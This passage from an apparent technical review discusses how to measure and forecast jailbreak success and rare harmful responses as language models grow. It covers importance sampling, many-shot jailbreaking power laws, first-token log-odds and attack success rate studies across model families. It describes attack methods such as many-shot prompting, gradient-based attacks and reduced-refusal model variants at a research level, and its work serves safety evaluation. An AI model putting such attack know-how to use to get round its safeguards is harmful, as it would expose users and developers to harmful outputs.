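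For the main experiment, a language model generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 queries and predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one harmful text rather than of every harmful answer.

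Across these settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a single curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is usually the worse error for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

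In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 full responses per query and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. This is closer to an ordinary jailbreak test, although a response can contain the keyword without being useful. Their forecasting method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

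The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from their failures or users who find new uses for a model. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries, and the experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. Jones and colleagues predict the risk from more queries to the same model, so a developer would need another method to predict how that risk changes with model size.

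### Estimating very small probabilities

Testers can often detect a smooth change below a test's resolution if they can estimate very small probabilities. Simple sampling is too slow for this, since an event with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear in 100,000 responses. *Importance sampling* is faster because it draws responses from a different source in which the event is more common, then corrects for the difference. If that source makes a particular harmful response 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as 1/1,000 of an occurrence.

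*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an early test on small models with one, two or four layers. ARC estimated the probability that an input would make a model choose one particular token. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling was the most accurate method. Extrapolating from the model's internal activations was less accurate but still better than simple sampling. Extrapolation could be useful when nobody can find an example of the failure, because importance sampling then gives an estimate of zero.

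Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) extended importance sampling to full responses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To show how much an ordinary test can miss, they first gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and compared one greedy response per request with 10,000 sampled responses. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response according to a StrongREJECT classifier.

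| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were almost indistinguishable under greedy decoding but 10 points apart after 10,000 samples. Some of the increase may come from mistakes by the judge, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge are possible. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a judge would flag 63% of perfectly safe requests at least once in 10,000 samples.

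For importance sampling, they made less safe versions of each model by altering its internal activations. They sampled responses from these versions and weighted each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple sampling to get matching results, and it could estimate probabilities of around 0.01% from 500 responses.

They then used the method to measure the effect of wording. Another model wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Some paraphrases changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability was 0.02% for one request and 45% for its riskiest paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor estimate for the request in general. If a change between two model sizes appears on a single wording, testers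 should check whether it also appears on paraphrases.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri use a less safe version of the model in another way. They mix the token scores of the original Qwen 3 4B with those of a version with its tendency to refuse removed. Compliance becomes rarer as the original model's share increases, and once the compliance rate is below 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls in a roughly straight line. They measure the rate for mixtures that still comply often enough for it to be measured, then extend the line to estimate the rate for the original model.

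The test used HarmBench requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. Some of these requests got at least one complying response in 100,000 samples, and others got none. The method separated the two groups as well as simple sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses, and better than importance sampling did. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but it is weaker evidence that the estimated probabilities are accurate.

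Both methods need a less safe version of the model. Angell and colleagues' method also needs access to the weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. Pernice and Aranguri tested only one model, and the straight line they rely on is an empirical pattern that may not hold for other models. If the line bends differently at different model sizes, the extrapolation could itself create a jump between sizes.

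## Continuous measures of compliance and what they miss

A test that only counts responses needs thousands of samples to tell a compliance probability of 0.1% from zero. Testers who can read a model's token probabilities can use less computation by calculating the probability of a given harmful response, even if it never turns up in a sample. The table lists this measure and three others that can change gradually where a pass/fail rate might jump.

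| Measure | What goes in | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of a fixed compliant response | A prompt and one prepared response | Probability of each token in a supplied text | Ignores every other way to comply |
| Log-odds of complying at the first tokens | A prompt and lists of typical openings | Next-token probabilities | Misses responses that change course later |
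| Compliance probability from sampling | A prompt, many sampled responses and a judge | Responses only | Can't tell very small probabilities from zero |
| Average harm score without a cut-off | Responses and a graded rubric | Responses only | Mixes how often a model helps with how well |

### A smooth curve behind an abrupt jailbreak

One attack fills a prompt with examples of an assistant giving the kind of answer the attacker wants. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that this attack never worked on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. In a chart of the success rate alone, the weakness would seem to appear suddenly somewhere in between.

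They also took harmful responses prepared in advance and calculated how likely the model was to produce exactly those texts. Averaged over many requests, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

NLL(n) = C × n^(−α) + K.

C sets the level of the curve, α sets how quickly extra examples take effect, and K is a floor. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

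Suppose the publisher's testers ask, "Was it the gardener?" after showing the assistant n examples of such questions with truthful answers. The assistant gives away the ending if it says "Yes". With C = 20, α = 1 and K = 0, the results would be:

| Examples in the prompt | NLL of "Yes" | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.0000002% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 64 | 0.31 | 73% |
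| 256 | 0.08 | 92% |

The NLL falls by a factor of four at every step. The probability is negligible in the first two rows and reaches 73% in the fourth. A tester who sampled 50 responses per row would probably see no failures with one or four examples, although the NLL had already fallen from 20 to 5. With K = 0, this is the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used for emergent abilities, except that it uses the number of examples instead of the number of parameters.

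The experiment gave one model increasingly long prompts, so by itself it isn't evidence about model size. But Anil and colleagues also compared sizes within the Claude 2.0 family, and on many tasks the larger models had a larger α, so the gap between two sizes depends on how many examples the testers use. If a small model had α = 0.5 in the publisher's test and a large one had α = 1, both would output "Yes" equally rarely after one example. After 16 examples, the small model would output it 0.7% of the time and the large one 29%.

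The calculation takes little compute because the model only has to process the prepared text once, without generating anything. However, the developer has to make token probabilities available. Anil and colleagues left Google's models out of their comparison because they couldn't get these probabilities.

### What safety training did to the curve

The formula separates the curve's level from its steepness, so it can show which one changes with safety training. Anil and colleagues tracked the level and the steepness during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The level rose, so harmful responses became less likely when the prompt contained no examples. The exponent α, which measures steepness, didn't fall, so adding examples still made harmful responses more likely.

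In the publisher's test, this kind of training might raise C from 20 to 80. With four examples, the probability of "Yes" would fall from 0.7% to about two in a billion, and the assistant would look safe. But 64 examples would have the same effect that 16 had before, and with 256 examples the assistant would still say "Yes" 73% of the time.

Anil and colleagues also trained against the attack itself. They fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to prompts with up to ten examples, then tested it with up to 30. The level again rose and the exponent barely changed. They concluded that such training delays the attack rather than preventing it, although a delay may be enough if the model accepts only short prompts.

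Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same power law in an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but their fine-tuning had a different effect. They trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, some of which showed it resisting the attack. For insulting replies, the slope on logarithmic axes went from −0.013 to 0.001, practically flat. On two sets of harmful requests held out of training, the slope became slightly positive.

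Prompt length may explain the disagreement. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with 8 to 65 examples and tested with at most 48, which is within the training range. Anil and colleagues tested with three times as many examples as they had trained on. A curve that is flat up to 48 examples could still start to fall at several hundred.

Ackerman and Panickssery also generated responses by greedy decoding and had two language models judge them. A filter on the user's text eliminated jailbreaks on three of the four datasets, even though all four curves still sloped downwards. The slope alone was therefore a poor predictor of whether the attack would work at the lengths the model accepts.

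### One compliant response among many

The main defect of this measure is that a prepared response is only one of a huge number of compliant ones, so its probability can fall while the total probability of complying rises.

Suppose the publisher's testers ask who killed the lighthouse keeper and measure the probability of the exact response "The gardener did it." In a small model this response has a probability of 10%, and all other complying responses together have 5%. In a larger model the figures are 2% and 38%. The total probability of complying rises from 15% to 40%, but the log-probability of the fixed response falls from −2.3 to −3.9, so the larger model wrongly appears safer.

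The log-probability of the fixed response is a sum of two terms:

ln P(fixed response) = ln P(complies) + ln P(fixed response | complies).

Testers want to know P(complies). The other term depends on how the model words its answers when it complies, and here it falls from −0.4 to −3.0. If a developer changed the assistant's writing style at one model size, this term could jump there even if willingness stayed the same. A change in the opposite direction could also hide a real jump in willingness.

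Exact wording hardly affects the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a one-word answer such as "Yes", but it dominates the NLL of longer answers. In Anil and colleagues' test of insulting replies, the attack eventually succeeded nearly every time. Yet their plots show that the fixed replies still had an NLL of roughly 100 after a few dozen examples, which corresponds to a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The level of such a figure is almost useless for estimating how often the model complies, so only changes in it can be informative.

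Even changes in NLL can mislead. When Anil and colleagues used reinforcement learning against the attack, the NLL of prepared *harmless* responses also rose, although the training was meant to encourage harmless behaviour. They attribute this to a growing difference between the model's own responses and the prepared texts. The same difference may explain part of the rise for harmful responses. The exponent could be affected too, because the examples in the prompt came from the same source as the prepared response. As the number of examples grows, the model may partly be learning that source's style rather than becoming more willing to cause harm.

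Averaging the NLL over prompts adds another distortion. Suppose one prompt has a compliance probability of 50% and another has one in a billion. Their average compliance probability is 25%, but their average NLL is 10.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.002%. If the second probability rises to one in a million, the average NLL drops by about 3.5 while the expected compliance rate hardly changes. This sensitivity is useful for early warning, but a few prompts that the model almost never complies with can determine the shape of the curve.

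In their forecasts of rare harmful responses, Jones and colleagues mainly measure the probability of one harmful sentence, which they acknowledge misses the same information in a different word order. They also tried the probability of a single revealing keyword at its place in the sentence. This takes equally little compute and gives higher probabilities, but it assumes that the attacker can write the beginning of the model's response. When they sampled full responses instead, the riskiest queries often followed roughly the same growth pattern as with the fixed sentence. This is reassuring about the overall trend, but the two measures could still disagree about individual queries.

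The best evidence for fixed responses comes from mathematics. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested eight Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on school and competition problems. The average probability the models gave to the benchmark's reference solutions predicted how often their own sampled solutions were correct. Forecasts for the largest model based on this probability were about as accurate as those based on training compute. On the school problems, the curve fitted to this probability was also far more stable. Its parameters settled using models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the largest, while the curve based on compute needed models within a factor of about 100 of the largest model's compute.

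Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why this works so well, given how many valid solutions a problem can have. One possibility is that the share of correct solutions resembling the reference changes smoothly as models grow. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text and had no refusal training. Chat models of different sizes may have gone through different post-training, so the relationship could easily fail to hold for refusals.

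### What the first few tokens reveal

Testers can also avoid choosing one full response by comparing typical openings. They add up the probabilities of tokens that usually begin a compliant response, do the same for refusals, and take the logarithm of the ratio. This requires only one pass through the model.

In the original lighthouse example, the assistant opens with "Sorry" 80% of the time, so the log-odds of any other opening are ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.4. To get from openings to compliance, testers also need to know what follows each one. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, write the compliance probability as a sum over all possible first tokens v:

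P(complies) = Σ P(v) × P(complies | v).

Suppose the assistant goes on to name the murderer 1% of the time after "Sorry", 90% after "The" and 60% after anything else. If the probabilities of these openings are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, its compliance probability is 17%. Suppose the next model has the same opening probabilities but often continues, "Sorry to spoil it, but it was the gardener." If it complies 30% of the time after "Sorry", its compliance probability is about 41%, but the log-odds at the first token are still −1.4.

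*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) checked how often the first word of a response fails to separate refusal from compliance. It compared each model's refusals with its responses to successful jailbreak versions of the same requests. Both responses began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 cases (10.0%) for a Llama model and 82 of 1,504 (5.5%) for Gemma 2. The overlap was rare for most jailbreak methods but very common for a few, so the accuracy of a first-word measure depends on the attack.

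*Beyond Attack Success Rate* tested a related measure on 720 jailbreak attempts against four open models. The measure compares the average raw scores a model gives to two fixed lists of English expressions, such as "Certainly" and "I cannot". Before the model had written anything, the measure ranked a random successful jailbreak above a random failed one 68% of the time. Averaged over the first five tokens, it did so 77% of the time, compared with 75% for searching for refusal phrases, but the confidence intervals for those two figures overlap. For one combination of model and attack, the measure was close to the 50% expected by chance.

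The same value of this measure can also mean different things in different models. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* therefore calibrates it separately for each combination of model and attack. Anyone who plots the uncalibrated measure against model size may mistake a change in the models' scoring for a change in safety. A service that reveals only the 20 most probable tokens also doesn't provide enough information for this measure.

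Zhou and Wang avoid word lists by measuring what follows each first token. They made three models start with each of the 100 most probable first tokens and sampled 100 continuations for each, up to 10,000 responses per prompt. For some plain harmful requests, the most probable first token led to no harmful continuations. On 53% of these requests for Gemma 3, 68% for Gemma 4 and 35% for Qwen 3.8, one or more of the other first tokens led to harmful continuations at least half the time.

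Many of these risky openings are unlikely. Zhou and Wang found that an average of 14% of Gemma 4's continuations were harmful when all 100 openings counted equally, but only 3.5% when each was weighted by its probability. The weighted figure estimates how often users would encounter harmful continuations, while the unweighted one is more relevant to attackers who can control how a response begins.

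Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, look further into the response without sampling it. Their method follows at most the two most probable tokens at each of eight steps, which gives up to 256 possible beginnings. A language model classifies each beginning, and the method adds up the probabilities of those classified as harmful. Four models gave no harmful responses to 100 plain requests under greedy decoding, but their totals ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B, a factor of about 100. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both had totals of 0.004.

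To test whether these totals predict behaviour, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 540 jailbreak prompts per model and scored them with a different judge. The rank correlation between the total and the sampled success rate ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across models. That is strong enough to find promising prompts for further testing, but too weak to replace sampling. Eight tokens are very little text for a judge to assess, and the method ignores all the less probable branches. The two Qwen models had the same total, but two sizes are too few to show a trend.

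### Sampled probabilities and graded scores

Repeated sampling estimates the compliance probability directly and works with any wording. It needs no access to token probabilities, so outside testers can use it on commercial models. However, the estimate applies to a particular temperature and judge, and it takes far more computation than a single pass through the model. Estimating a probability also makes sense if safety training suppresses unsafe responses without excluding them, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest. They found such responses to prompts that a model had at first refused.

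A test with no successes has no finite log-odds. A common remedy, which Zhou and Wang use for some of their estimates, is to replace c successes in n samples with (c + ½)/(n + 1). With zero successes, this gives 0.5% (log-odds of −5.3) for 100 samples and 0.005% (log-odds of −9.9) for 10,000.

These values depend only on the number of samples, so they can still hide a steady rise across the smaller models. Testers should mark such points as upper limits rather than estimates.

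A graded harm score, such as the average StrongREJECT score, avoids a pass/fail cut-off, but like a success rate, it mixes a model's willingness to help with its competence. An average of 0.2 could mean that a model gives excellent help 20% of the time, or weak help every time.

Greedy decoding still has a threshold even when the cut-off is removed. If the publisher's assistant scores 0.8 when it complies and 0 when it refuses, a fall in its probability of complying from 73% to 27% lowers its average score from 0.58 to 0.22 under sampling, but from 0.8 to 0 under greedy decoding.

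### Probability on competing answers

A log-probability can be smooth and still predict a published score poorly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the log-probability of the correct answer through each step of the calculation that produces an accuracy score. They used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

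On a science test called ARC Challenge, the correlation between a question's score and training compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Converting this to a probability left the ranking of models unchanged. Dividing that probability by the total probability of all the listed answers reduced the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to about 40%, and converting the result to accuracy reduced it further.

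Most of the loss of predictability came from the wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer to a four-way question has a probability of 0.4. The model gets the question right if the three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6, so predicting the 0.4 exactly isn't enough to predict the result. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tended to rise together with compute, but that for any given probability of the correct answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. These variations don't cancel out when testers average over many questions.

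The Brier score is continuous but still hard to predict, since it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to wrong answers. This qualifies the earlier argument about emergent abilities, in which switching to the Brier score made some jumps disappear.

The way probability is divided among different refusals doesn't affect the sampled compliance probability, which adds up the probabilities of all complying responses. It makes a large difference under greedy decoding, because refusals tend to share an opening and compliant answers don't. The log-probability of a fixed compliant response contains no information about refusals, so a value of −3.9 is compatible with a model that refuses 98% of the time and with one that never refuses.

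The log-odds of complying against refusing take refusals into account, but they can leave out a third outcome. Suppose a small version of the publisher's assistant complies with 5% of requests, refuses 5% and rambles in response to the other 90%. A larger version complies with 20%, refuses 75% and rambles in response to 5%. The compliance probability has quadrupled, yet the log-odds have fallen from 0 to −1.3. The larger model gives away more endings, but it also refuses far more often when it understands the question. Testers would conclude that the larger model is less safe from the compliance probability alone but safer from the log-odds alone, so they need to report all three shares when they compare sizes.

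## What happens to refusal and jailbreak rates as models grow

Few studies of model size report refusals, compliance and rambling separately. Most give only one attack success rate (ASR) for each of a few sizes. Larger models were harder to jailbreak in some studies, about equally hard in others and easier in at least one. If a rate changes abruptly between sizes, converting it to log-odds shows whether the percentage scale caused the jump.

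### Two early studies

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic asked 324 crowdworkers to provoke bad behaviour from four kinds of assistant, each built with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The assistants trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. The trend was flat for the other three kinds: a plain language model, a model prompted to be helpful and harmless, and a system that wrote 16 drafts and offered only the least harmful. The last was the hardest to attack at every size, although it often stayed harmless by being evasive.

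Ganguli and colleagues had attackers rate their own success from 0 to 4 and used a separate model to score how harmless the responses were. They averaged these grades without a pass/fail cut-off, and they describe a trend rather than a jump. However, the assistant's size wasn't the only thing that changed, because the preference model that guided the reinforcement learning grew along with it.

Two years later, *HarmBench* (2024) reported no correlation between size and robustness within six model families, using four attacks on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For example, one gradient-based attack succeeded on 31.8% of requests with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 30.2% with the 13-billion one, a difference of less than 0.1 in log-odds. The same attack succeeded on 5.9% of requests with a different 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained against it, which is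 2.0 lower in log-odds than Llama 2 at the same size.

The HarmBench judge counts a clear attempt as a success even if the answer contains mistakes, so it mainly measures a model's willingness to comply. Requests for copyrighted text are an exception, because the response has to contain the text itself. On these requests the largest models had a higher attack success rate, probably because smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text. The rest of the benchmark showed no trend with model size.

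### Size with and without safety training

Howe and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes. Their main experiments used ten Pythia models, the largest roughly 1,000 times the size of the smallest. They turned these models into classifiers, which might decide, for instance, whether an email is spam, and attacked them by adding text to the input. An attack succeeded if it made a classifier change a correct answer to a wrong one.

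Larger models were often more robust, but not on every task. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, a gradient-based attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% against the largest. In detecting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. In comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly mixed.

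Unlike these classifiers, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 had safety training, and their ASR on harmful requests fell with each increase in size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The true trend may be steeper, because the study's filter for requests already refused in plain form probably makes the small models look more robust than they are. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each safety example. Another of their experiments supports this, since larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of training on attacked inputs to reach a given level of robustness.

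The clearest pattern was that attack success rate (ASR) rose smoothly with the computation spent on an attack, for models of every size, both with and without defensive training. The shape of a chart of ASR against model size therefore depends on the attack strength chosen. A very strong attack would put ASR near 100% for most sizes and a very weak one would put it near 0%, so Howe and colleagues used different strengths for different tasks.

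The Pythia spam classifiers received defensive training that used only 0.001% as much computation as their original training. This cut an attack's success rate from about 50% to less than 10%, a fall of more than 2.2 in log-odds.

### A bend in the Qwen2.5 results

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) reports some of the steepest falls in jailbreak attack success rate (ASR) as models grow. Pal sent twelve models 400 harmful requests in plain form, then the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. Two model families had three sizes each. The table adds the log-odds of each jailbreak ASR and their drop from the previous size, scaled to a tenfold increase in parameters.

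| Model | Plain requests | With jailbreak | Log-odds with jailbreak | Fall per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 0.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | −1.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 0.6 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | −1.6 | 1.2 |

The Llama results are close to a straight line, but Qwen2.5's ASR fell almost three times as fast in log-odds above 7 billion parameters as below. The percentage scale didn't create this bend, because the fall steepens slightly less on that scale, from 17 to 38 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The bend also appears for plain requests, with falls of 0.3 in log-odds below 7 billion parameters and 1.6 above.

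Chance variation in the responses probably doesn't explain the bend in Qwen's results. If the 400 responses from each model are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between Qwen's two slopes runs from about 0.7 to 1.7. For Llama, the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9, which includes zero, so there is no clear sign of a bend. Even if Qwen's bend is real, it doesn't show that ASR dropped suddenly. No Qwen model between 7 and 72 billion parameters was tested, so ASR could have fallen steadily over that range or all at once.

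Pal also ran the small and large models differently. The small ones ran on a free cloud processor, compressed to 4 bits (quantized), and the large ones on commercial services with their own sampling settings. In both families, the switch falls between the second and third sizes, which is also where Qwen's curve bends. Pal didn't run any model both ways, which would have measured the effect of the switch.

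The switch would have to account for a fall of about 1.2 in log-odds to straighten Qwen's line. The same effect on Llama would slow its fall from 1.0 to 0.3 per tenfold increase and bend that line the other way, so one shared effect can't straighten both lines. The effect could still differ between families, and the Llama comparison also mixes two generations of model.

Judge error is another possible cause. Pal's judge agreed with a human checker least on the models with the highest ASR. Agreement was 0.71 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.91 for the largest, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Confused replies, which neither clearly refused nor clearly complied, made up 31% of replies from the smallest Qwen model, 12% from the middle one and 1% from the largest.

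As a stress test, Pal assumed that the judge had wrongly counted every confused reply as a success, and subtracted them all. Qwen's ASRs become 39.7%, 38.9% and 11.2%, so its log-odds barely change up to 7 billion parameters and then fall by 1.6 per tenfold increase in size. This correction makes Qwen's bend sharper and gives Llama a slight one, with falls of 0.4 and then 0.8. Applying the judge-error formula with Pal's assumed sensitivity of 90% and false-positive rate of 1% leaves Qwen's falls at 0.9 and then 2.1.

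Elsewhere in the same data, the percentage scale does exaggerate how much less effective jailbreak templates are on larger models. The templates raised the attack success rate of the smallest Qwen model by 59 percentage points and that of the largest by only 11, but in log-odds the increases were 2.9 and 2.1. Across all twelve models, the log-odds increases ranged from 1.7 to 2.9, with little difference between small and large models once Pal allowed for false positives.

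### Attackers and targets

Another way to study growth is to compare a model's capability with its attacker's. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write jailbreaks for other language models. It tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

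They report that attack success "drops sharply" once the target is more capable than the attacker, yet they model the results for each target as a straight line on the log-odds scale. The horizontal axis is the capability gap, the log-odds of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the log-odds of the target's. For example, an attacker that scores 50% has an advantage of about one unit over a target that scores 27%.

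The median slope was 1.73, so each unit of advantage adds 1.73 to the log-odds of success. If an attacker succeeds half the time, losing one unit of advantage lowers its success rate to 15%, and losing a second lowers it to 3%. The percentage drops sharply even though the fitted line is straight in log-odds and has no threshold.

When the attacker and target are equally capable, the fitted lines give an attack success rate of about 95% for Qwen2.5-32B, 39% for Llama-3.1-8B and less than 2% for Llama-2-7B. The point at which attacks stop working therefore depends heavily on the target's training, with no common threshold at equal capability.

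The lines fit moderately well, explaining on average 64% of the variation in log-odds, with a range of 41% to 81% between targets. Panfilov and colleagues compared several definitions of the capability gap, but they didn't test whether a line with a step would fit better. Their data are also coarse near zero. When none of the 50 requests succeeded, they entered the ASR as 1%, so all such results have log-odds of −4.6.

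The three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 were much harder to jailbreak than their capability would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues left these four models out when they fitted a curve to the highest attack success rate that any attacker achieved against each target. The curve explained 83% of the variation among the remaining targets. The researchers suspect that the four outliers had unusually heavy safety training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

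Panfilov and colleagues also tested their curves on models not used to fit them. The curve for Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results for closed models from OpenAI and Google, all of which were more capable than any attacker. This is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to produce the curve. But they tried the curves of several model families and report that Qwen's generalised best, so its success may be partly luck.

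The steepest part of the fall across targets begins where targets overtake the strongest attacker, at an MMLU-Pro score of about 62%. Nearly all the targets above that score were closed models, whose scores Panfilov and colleagues took from other sources instead of measuring them. This steep fall therefore coincides with a change of developer and a change in how capability was scored, a weakness similar to the one in Pal's study.

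### Seven sizes of Qwen2.5

The fitted lines can also help check the bend in Pal's results, because Panfilov and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same hardware with greedy decoding. The table shows the ASR that two attackers of fixed capability would achieve against each size, calculated from the published fits.

| Target | ASR, attacker scoring 25% | Log-odds | ASR, attacker scoring 40% | Log-odds |
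|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 87% | 1.9 | 93% | 2.6 |
| 1.5B | 67% | 0.7 | 91% | 2.3 |
| 3B | 70% | 0.8 | 91% | 2.3 |
| 7B | 70% | 0.9 | 91% | 2.4 |
| 14B | 48% | −0.1 | 71% | 0.9 |
| 32B | 47% | −0.1 | 82% | 1.5 |
| 72B | 37% | −0.5 | 71% | 0.9 |

ASR hardly changes between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, then is lower at every larger size. From 7 to 72 billion, its log-odds fall by about 1.4 per tenfold increase in size against both attackers. From 0.5 to 7 billion, they fall by 0.9 against the weaker attacker and 0.2 against the stronger one. The trend bends as Pal's does, although somewhat less against the weaker attacker. All seven models ran in the same way, so Pal's switch of service is less likely to be the whole explanation.

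Most of the fall comes between 7 and 14 billion parameters, which could look like a jump on the log-odds scale. However, the 14-billion-parameter model was a version for very long inputs, so its training differed from that of the models closest to it in size. Against the stronger attacker, the 32-billion model was easier to jailbreak than the 14-billion one. The figures also come from fitted lines rather than direct measurements, and the line for the smallest model is the least reliable of the seven.

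### When larger models are easier to jailbreak

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite trend in five reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training smaller models on a larger model's output. The table gives the ASR for plain requests, a gradient-based attack and an attack that targets the model's written reasoning.

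| Model size | Plain requests | Gradient-based attack | Attack on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 34% | 33% | 36% |
| 7B | 41% | 43% | 44% |
| 8B | 42% | 45% | 44% |
| 14B | 42% | 36% | 46% |
| 32B | 40% | 55% | 52% |

For plain requests, the rate is nearly flat from 7 billion parameters onwards. The attack on reasoning succeeds a little more often with each increase in size. Only the gradient-based attack's success rate rises abruptly, by 19 points, or 0.8 in log-odds, between the two largest models. This apparent jump depends on one model's low result, at 14 billion parameters. Without that result, the log-odds rise by about 0.7 per tenfold increase in size both below and above 8 billion.

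These models also differ in more than size, because DeepSeek built the 8-billion-parameter one on a Llama model and the other four on Qwen models. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to safety training that didn't keep pace with capability, but they didn't compare against a version with more safety training. Their tables also contain identical figures for two different attacks at all five sizes, probably because of a copying error. The results are reasonable evidence that ASR needn't fall with size, but weak evidence about the shape of the rise.

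### How training obscures the effect of size

Two models of the same size can differ more in harmful compliance than a small and a large model from the same family. On the toxic prompts of one benchmark, Al Hasan and Biswas measured harmful compliance of 0.16% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 29.71% for DeepSeek-R1-7B. DeepSeek built its model on a math version of the same Qwen model, so the two share an architecture and differ mainly in later training. The difference in log-odds is 5.6, and at the steepest rate in Pal's data, size would have to grow more than 600-fold to produce it.

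Smaller differences of this kind are common. In Pal's tests, the jailbreak ASR was 25.4% for Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 53.8% for the slightly smaller Llama-3.2-3B. That difference is 1.2 in log-odds, about the same as the effect of a tenfold increase in size within the Llama family. Some of it may come from decoding, which was greedy for Phi and used sampling for Llama.

These differences are smaller between models in the same family, but they don't disappear. Developers can train each size with different examples, a different amount of reinforcement learning or a different teacher model, and they rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to check.

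Having only three sizes makes this much worse. Suppose chance differences in training typically move each model's log-odds up or down by 0.5, regardless of its size. With three models spaced like Pal's Qwen models, the difference between the two slopes would typically be about 1.1 even if the underlying trend were straight, and the observed difference was 1.2. Sending each model more requests wouldn't help, because that would only measure the same three models more precisely. Researchers would need more sizes, or several separately trained models of each size.

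### Refusal rates near 100%

System cards usually compare a new model with its predecessor, so they show the combined effect of size, data and training. Their headline rates are often so close to 100% that large changes are hard to see in the percentages.

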